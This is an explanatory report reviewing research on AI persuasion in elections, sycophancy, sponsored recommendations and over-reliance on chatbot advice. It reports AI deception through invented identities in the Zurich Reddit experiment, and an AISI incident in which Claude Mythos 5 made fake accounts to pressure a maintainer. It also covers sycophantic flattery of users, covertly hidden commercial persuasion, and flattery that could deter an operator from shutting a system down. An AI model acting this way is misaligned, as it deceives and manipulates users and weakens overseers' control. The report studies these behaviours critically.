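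Unlike chatbot companies, campaigns can argue openly, but they first have to get voters to talk to them. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both getting voters to talk and persuading them. In their first survey experiment, a chat with Claude and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as the chatbot. The Claude models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

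To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message, or $3.68 per conversation including computing costs. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, persuading one voter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, lowered it to $48.

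The researchers' estimate of $100 per persuaded voter for traditional campaigning assumes a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, at 5 cents a view. People watch less attentively at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100. With the median answer, it would have been about $7.

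So chatbots appear cheaper only because of a very pessimistic assumption about advertisements. The researchers made this assumption because field experiments usually find that contact from a campaign changes few votes, and because professionals tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. But they also assumed that the chatbot would be just as effective outside the survey, even though people who came from the Meta advertisements seemed less engaged than the paid participants.

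Their data also show how much a chatbot's effect depends on getting people to talk to it. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 5% of those 73 changed their minds, the campaign would persuade 0.044% of everyone who saw the advertisement. That is close to the 0.05% that the researchers assume for YouTube, because under these assumptions a conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as a video but reaches about a hundredth as many people.

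Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) reports the conclusion, from the version published in 2026, that traditional methods are also easier to use on a large scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

### Texts and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns tried chatbots on real voters in 2026, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that even Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used them. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group aligned with the Democrats hired a service called Convos to message more than a million voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. The messages led to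 more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

That is a response rate of about 1%, almost the same as for the Meta advertisements. If these conversations also had an effect of 5 percentage points, a million text messages gained the candidate about 500 votes. She won by a large margin, so those votes didn't change the result. Tadepalli reports that another campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

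Campaigns may want these bots for other reasons. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that the bots record what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages. Others in the texting business told NPR that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated advertisements, at least $187 million by the count Tadepalli cites. Republicans accounted for about 90% of it and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

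This is weak evidence about AI persuasion. Campaigns used AI to make the advertisements, but viewers still saw short videos that couldn't respond to them. Advertisements that ran for weeks would have influenced the polls as well as the vote, and no one can observe how Republicans would have done without them. The results make it unlikely that AI advertisements caused a large late swing toward Republicans, but an effect of half a point would have been too small to detect.

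### Covert accounts

Persuasive AI should also be useful to foreign influence operations. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

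But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. It can't see operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Its reports are good evidence that many operations fail, but they can't show whether a few succeed.

One covert test did appear to change minds. Researchers from the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. According to Linch, the AI did better than about 98% of the forum's real users. Some of its accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

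The people who argued with these accounts had not agreed to be in an experiment and did not know they were talking to a machine. Some may have told a supposed victim or counselor things they would never have told a computer. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. Linch calls the experiment unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people would also lie.

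The experiment does show that AI can persuade people who haven't been told to expect it. But people go to r/ChangeMyView to read long arguments against their own views, so they pay closer attention than people usually do. The result also can't separate the quality of the AI's arguments from the effect of its lies, because readers give more weight to a comment from someone claiming painful experience than to an anonymous argument. And although the AI did better than other users, that doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

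Hinton warns about a system that tries to persuade one particular person. The UK AI Security Institute saw something closer to that in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts during a test to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted, but a maintainer has to listen as part of the job, as does the person who could switch off the system Hinton describes.

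### The skeptics and the replies to them

Tadepalli and Simon accept that AI is persuasive in experiments but doubt that this will matter nearly as much elsewhere, mainly because people's attention is hard to get. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, similarly predicted in The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people even to engage with campaign chatbots. The response rates of 1% to 2% suggest that he was right.

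Tadepalli adds that experiments also make the second step easier, because participants let the chatbot write long, coherent paragraphs and treat it as a trustworthy source. He also suspects that people who agree to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That suspicion is his weakest point, because debunking chatbots weakened belief even among people who called a conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world. His other points fit the eight-week experiment well, since the chatbot lost most of its persuasive power when it had only a sentence or two in a conversation about something else.

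If AI could move whole electorates, as the phrase "superhuman persuasion" might suggest, somebody should have noticed by now. But the absence of visible effects doesn't rule out small ones, because polls routinely miss by several points and an election has no control group. If 1% of a million voters reply to a chatbot and it persuades 5% of them, the result changes by 0.05 percentage points, which nobody could detect. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots might also cancel each other out.

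Small effects can still decide a close vote, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose four million people vote in a referendum, and a quarter of them regularly use a chatbot whose maker has secretly told it to favor Yes. A shift of 1 percentage point among those million people would move 10,000 votes from No to Yes and change the margin by 20,000. The real figure would probably be lower, because some users would already support Yes, and because a heavily debated referendum leaves less room for persuasion than basic income does. The maker would also risk discovery, since anyone can ask a chatbot questions and compare its answers. But it would not have to pay for attention, because people already use its chatbot for other reasons.

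The strongest reason for caution is that people are using chatbots more during elections. A summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that just over 1% of the use of Anthropic's products was election-related in the weeks before the 2024 American vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in 2026, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 10% touched on politics. The two election figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one includes business use and covers several weeks. But the share on Election Day in 2026 was about ten times what it had been in late September.

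Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask Claude to help them choose in judicial races and on ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who couldn't decide between candidates for mayor and wanted to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another Democrat.

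Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot will be hard to persuade, because they tend to be the most politically engaged. That may be true of a presidential election, but even someone who follows politics closely may know nothing about the candidates for county judge. A voter who asks a chatbot about them will read the answer, has no firm opinion that would make her resist it, and may vote within the hour, before its effect fades. The eight-week experiment didn't test this situation, because its chatbot added remarks to conversations about other things.

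## Influence inside everyday answers: slant, flattery and sponsorship

When a voter asks a chatbot about the candidates for county judge, the answer will leave things out, as every answer does. It might give one candidate three sentences and another only one, or mention one man's endorsements and his rival's unpaid taxes. This may happen because the operator wants someone to win, because training gave the model a leaning, or because the chatbot is tailoring its answer to information about her. She sees only the answer, so she can't tell which of these reasons applies, if any.

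Researchers can test whether answers are slanted by sending the same question from many people's accounts and comparing the replies. They can also count the persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations. Neither method shows whether the answers change anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign people to assistants with different slants and ask for their opinions afterward.

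### Persuasion without instructions

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted the persuasive techniques in chatbots' replies. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations. Five models each discussed every question with a simulated user in 15 different reply styles, such as venting or arguing. They did this once with instructions to be persuasive and once without, for a total of 6,000 conversations. Another model checked the replies for 40 such techniques.

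Even when chatbots were not instructed to persuade, all but three of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. Among 372 Reddit comments on the same questions, 63% contained a technique and 23% appealed to logic. The commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. It is hard to explain anything without giving reasons, so a measure that counts reasons as persuasion will label nearly every explanation persuasive. The users were also simulated, so no real person's opinion could change. The comparison with deliberate persuasion is more informative. About 21% of ordinary replies encouraged the user to reflect, compared with 4% when the models had instructions to persuade.

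In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British participants to rate their own view of feminism before and after the experiment, from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). In between, most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to hold one of these two positions or assigned it no position, and they never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead.

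Compared with the control group, people who talked with the chatbot that had no assigned position moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough", with an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 0.6. This is equivalent to 3.7 points on a 0–100 scale, less than half of what deliberate persuasion usually achieves in such experiments. The chatbot assigned to the "not far enough" side moved people 0.96 points toward that position, while the one assigned to the opposite side moved them only 0.38 points toward its position.

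Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o's training gave it a leaning, and its behavior fits that explanation. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the other side. But the researchers acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may simply be scarcer. People may also have given a more socially acceptable answer after discussing feminism with someone, even a machine. The experiment shows that a chatbot can shift opinions without instructions to persuade, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because it covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

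### Suggestions for the next sentence

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a writing assistant that offers to finish sentences could change the writer's mind without seeming to argue for anything. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favored one answer. The slant of the suggestions affected what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and shifted the writers' own answers in a survey afterward.

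The same group later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026). The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the effect at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that even people who didn't accept the suggested text changed their views.

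That is about as large as the effect of the openly persuasive chat about basic income in the study by Velez and colleagues. The issues and participants differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than prewritten arguments, which are a more direct form of persuasion.

One explanation is that people come to believe what they write, but this can't be the whole story if people who rejected the suggestions also changed their opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes another, based on how people worked with an opinionated assistant. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant offered. Suppose a woman writing about the death penalty sees five suggestions about wrongful convictions and none about victims' families. She can reject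 the three she finds weak and still write a one-sided post, and perhaps form a more one-sided opinion. *Reactive Writers* did not test whether this process causes opinions to change, so it remains a plausible mechanism.

### The same question from 160 accounts

The researchers in those experiments biased the assistants on purpose. Slant in a commercial chatbot is sometimes obvious, as in May 2025, when Grok's replies in unrelated conversations mentioned claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. A slanted answer to a question about South Africa would have been harder to spot, because users rarely see the answers other people get.

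Princeton researchers made that comparison for ChatGPT just before the 2026 midterms. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to send questions, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. It sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without being shown which setting had produced it.

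The researchers had to repeat questions because ChatGPT answers differently each time. If an answer with memory scores 0.5 and one without it scores 0, the difference could be chance. The researchers therefore compared such differences with those between two answers without memory, and found that they were larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

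The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came from what the answers emphasized, with no substantial difference in sources or tone.

These figures are small and preliminary, and they show a slant toward views people already held, which is closer to flattery than to persuasion. Some of the difference may be harmless. For example, a user who has often asked about rent may get an answer that dwells on housing policy, which one party talks about more. The audit can't show whether the answers influenced anybody, and because it measured what memory adds, it couldn't detect a slant that all of ChatGPT's answers share.

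### How chatbots learn to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Ask ChatGPT*, say it probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards the chatbot using a preference model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will like. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a true one, and the preference model learns this too. If enough people rate "your business plan is very promising" above a list of the plan's flaws, the chatbot will learn to praise business plans, even though nobody intended it to.

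In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI had to withdraw it three days after starting the release. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had helped keep sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the chatbot's memory made the problem worse. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style before the release, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on good results from its other tests. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

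Milder sycophancy is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from before that update. They counted how often a reply approved of something the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear side. On general advice requests, the models approved far more often than people did. When Reddit readers had agreed that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

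The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. It appears to be the average of these two figures and a 48-point gap on the general requests. If so, it means 49 percentage points, which is a much bigger difference than a 49% relative increase. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero by design.

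### What flattery does to judgment

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half got one instructed to do the opposite, according to the 2025 preprint. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

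These numbers compare praise with blame, and no group talked with a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to design. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict affects how people judge their own behavior, but it doesn't measure how much harm flattery does compared with getting no advice.

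In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Some thought a person had written it and others knew it came from an AI. They trusted the AI less, but its approval affected them just as much. People who saw their adviser as objective were affected more. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view.

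In the live conversations, people rated the answers of the chatbot that took their side as better, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. That last rating is the evidence for the "dependence" in the article's title, but it is a stated intention after one conversation, and nobody checked whether these people came back. Still, it suggests that a company trying to please its users would have little commercial reason to make a chatbot less agreeable.

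A similar pattern appears in politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, as Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* explains, and then talked with a randomly assigned chatbot. A brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. They considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and a chatbot that challenged them highly biased.

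Rathje and colleagues also separated one-sided facts from validation, which usually occur together in flattery. The one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. The voice study on feminism had similar results. People liked sycophantic conversations more and found the chatbot more persuasive in them, but sycophancy was not associated with any change of opinion. This was a weak test, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, and it could have missed an effect of nearly half a point.

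*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why one-sided facts can mislead even a careful thinker. Someone who learns from examples usually assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world, but a sycophantic AI picks examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague dislikes him. An incident between them has a 60% chance of looking unfriendly if she does and a 30% chance if she doesn't, so each unfriendly incident in a fair sample would double the odds that she dislikes him. He tells a chatbot about the past month, and it points to three unfriendly incidents. He treats them as a fair sample, so his odds go from 1:1 to 8:1 and he becomes 89% sure. But if the chatbot would have found three such incidents in any month, whether or not she disliked him, they aren't evidence that she does,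 and he should still be at 50%. Checking the facts wouldn't have helped him, because all three incidents happened.

In the accompanying experiment, people tried to discover a rule behind number sequences. When an ordinary GPT model helped them, their confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds, though the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 10. Random sequences that fitted the true rule helped people more, because some contradicted their expectations.

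### Why flattery is a different danger

Flattery confirms the views people already have instead of changing them, so the usual way of measuring persuasion can miss its effect. Suppose half the residents of a town support stricter gun control and rate it 70 out of 100, while the other half oppose it and rate it 30. A chatbot that argues for gun control and moves everyone up by 6 points raises the average from 50 to 56. A flattering chatbot moves the supporters up to 76 and the opponents down to 24. The average is still 50, so a study that compared it with a control group's average would report no effect, even though the gap between the two halves has grown from 40 points to 52.

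People are also less likely to resist flattery than an attempt to change their minds. Someone who notices that a chatbot is trying to persuade her can argue back or close the window, but few people argue with a chatbot that agrees with them. Ordinary training on user approval can produce flattery even when nobody wants a particular result. It does the most harm to people who came for a second opinion, because they leave more confident in the view they already held.

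Over a long conversation, agreement can also lead people to new beliefs. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes how a user offers a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot affirms too. In the mathematical model it reports on, even a perfectly rational user can fall into this spiral. Agreement might be enough to stop an operator from pressing the off switch if he already hopes the system is safe, whereas Hinton's argument assumes that the system must talk him out of it.

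### Five days of advice

A chatbot that remembers its users could presumably flatter and persuade them better over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied how people's reactions change with repeated use. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of the user's earlier conversations. In another, it had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and in a third, it had no information about the user.

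Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more receptive to its advice. Personalization had little to do with these changes. Perceived closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Participants with a personalized chatbot were less receptive to its advice on the first day. How much it knew about them is unlikely to be the reason, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. Its instructions on how to personalize may have made its advice less welcome.

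The most worrying result is that after five days, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had a profile didn't become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of these changes may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. It also lasted only five days, while people use commercial chatbots for months or years, and it didn't test whether the chatbot could change anyone's views on a subject in which the chatbot had a stake.

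### Sponsored books

Companies that sell things have a stake in a chatbot's answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. Participants could expect to receive the book they chose. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly chose one in five of the books it showed to be sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

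| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

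The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The first two rows are close, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points. Hiding the persuasion reduced that gain by about 60%, but only 14.6% of the people who used this subtle version noticed any bias. Velez and colleagues found a similar trade-off between influencing people and avoiding discovery in their covert experiment.

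The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, a difference that could be chance. But the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, so this is poor evidence that labels do nothing. The researchers tested the labeled and unlabeled versions a few weeks apart on separately recruited groups, which makes this comparison less reliable than the one among the first three rows.

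The chatbots praised the sponsored books, wrote on average 67 more words about each, and described the others flatly or with caveats. They rarely invented facts. Of these tactics, the faint praise for the alternatives was most closely linked to people choosing a sponsored book. The experiment left the tactics to the models, so the link may not be causal, but the pattern resembles what the biased writing assistants did. Readers are less likely to wonder about a book that got one dull sentence than to question an enthusiastic recommendation.

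Afterward, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded participants really wanted what they had chosen. But about two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Most of them apparently didn't care much which book they got, which would make them easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about another 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

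People would probably put up more resistance over a laptop or a pension, where a bad choice costs them something. On the other hand, a real advertiser would pay the chatbot to push books that each reader was already inclined to buy, rather than books picked at random.

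## Whether people check what a chatbot tells them

A mistaken or slanted answer does little harm to someone who checks it elsewhere before relying on it. A growing number of people would need to do this. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so AI answers also reach people who never open a chatbot. According to Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to look up information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news.

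Most surveys of whether people trust and check chatbots are about news, although news is a fairly minor use of them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of people worldwide in a year. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports that 19% of people in the United States get news from chatbots at least sometimes. That is about twice the 9% Pew Research Center found in August 2025, though different pollsters ran the two surveys.

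Only 20% of people worldwide said they trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among people who used chatbots and 17% among those who didn't. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them.

### What people say they check, and what they do

The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original news source. That is nearly half of those who could have clicked, because only 9% used chatbots for news. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) puts the share among chatbot news users at 42%. These users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news.

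Other surveys found less checking. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers six countries, a third of people said they consistently clicked the source links in AI search answers and 28% said they rarely or never did. The National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release and therefore weak evidence, reports that 17.4% of American AI users always verify what AI tells them, 46% check the sources it cites, and 72% turn to Google when they want to check an answer. Since Google often puts an AI summary at the top of its results, some of them are probably checking one AI answer against another.

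About 24% of Americans use a chatbot to fact-check things they have seen or heard, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

People appear to check much less often than these self-reports suggest. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to verify it. People may remember being more careful than they were, or give pollsters the answer that sounds responsible. But the low click rate also exaggerates how often people neglect to check. Some answers, such as a shop's opening hours, don't need verifying, and people can check a summary against the ordinary search results below it without clicking its links.

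A user who doubts an answer can also challenge the chatbot, which takes less effort than looking elsewhere. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to 2,310 scripted challenges that contained no new evidence, such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. An apology, praise or some other sign of support for the user appeared in 85% of replies, and more than half of the apologies came with an unchanged answer.

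Models differed widely in how often they abandoned a claim when challenged. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A user who objects to an answer and sees it withdrawn has therefore learned little about whether it was wrong. Challenges were more useful for questions that called for health advice, because 57% of those replies referred the user to an outside authority, often a doctor.

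How much this matters depends on how often the answers are wrong, and that varies too much between questions for a single error rate to mean much. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash six questions about visual details in films. The models were often right on five, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All three got the sixth wrong, which asked what vehicle a character drives in a less well-known Italian comedy. A user who doesn't know the film can't easily tell whether her question is one the models tend to get right.

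### Testing for over-reliance

When people use chatbots in everyday life, researchers seldom know which answers were wrong or what the user would have thought without them. The standard test avoids both problems. Researchers choose questions with known answers and randomly assign people to answer either alone or with AI advice that the researchers have made right or wrong. They then measure how often people follow the advice, how many questions they get right and how confident they are. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance only if the person could have done better alone, so researchers use the unaided group to estimate how well people do without the AI.

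Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and online. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

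| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, its advice right | 71.0% |
| AI available, its advice wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Having the AI available raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its advice was wrong.

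Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of the work to a tool but keep judging the result. Across the three experiments, people who consulted an AI that was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its advice and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

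The 73.2% probably overstates how often people surrendered their judgment, because it is based only on their answers and not on how they reached them. It would include anyone who had already decided that the ball costs 10 cents and opened the chat to confirm it, as well as anyone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so many people may well have reached the tempting answer by themselves.

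In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but their accuracy still depended heavily on whether the AI was right. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. When the advice was right, their accuracy was 81%, compared with 69% in the control group. The money and the feedback came together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

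Participants were more likely to follow bad advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short reasoning test. Wharton Executive Education (2026) uses this research to present AI as a third mode of thought "as influential in today's decision making as intuition and deliberation". The research used only seven puzzles, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

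### The disappearing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but a person who isn't sure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. For each of the six film questions, participants could give an answer, write "I don't know" or leave a blank. Those in the AI groups had access to Step 3.5 Flash, a Chinese model that was almost always wrong on these questions. The model answered live in the first experiment. The later experiments used recordings of its wrong answers so that technical failures could not affect the results.

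| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI → AI | Correct: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2: people rate their confidence | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: payment rule shown with every question | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
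| 4: AI answer appears automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

"I don't know" answers nearly vanished in every experiment, whether people asked for the advice or it appeared unasked, as in a search summary. The largest fall was from 44% to 3%. Across the unpaid groups, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, but average confidence in the second experiment rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

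The AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. In the unpaid groups of the third experiment, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87% of the total, while "I don't know" answers fell by 30 percentage points and correct answers fell by 17. So some people must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have gotten right, whether they knew the answer or guessed it.

In the unpaid groups, participants lost no money for a wrong answer and earned none for declining to answer, so writing down whatever the AI suggested was a reasonable way to get through a survey that paid 30 pence. Their high confidence suggests that they believed the answers, but the paid groups are a better test because those participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

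The payments helped a little. In the third experiment, they reduced the number of questions people asked the AI about from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Among people with AI access, the share of correct answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments that tested payment. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by about 6 points in the last two of these experiments but hardly changed in the first, and that share was still far below the level among people without AI.

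Under the payment rules, answering a question earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, the average person with AI access got 16% of the six questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents. The average person without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, a loss of about 3 cents.

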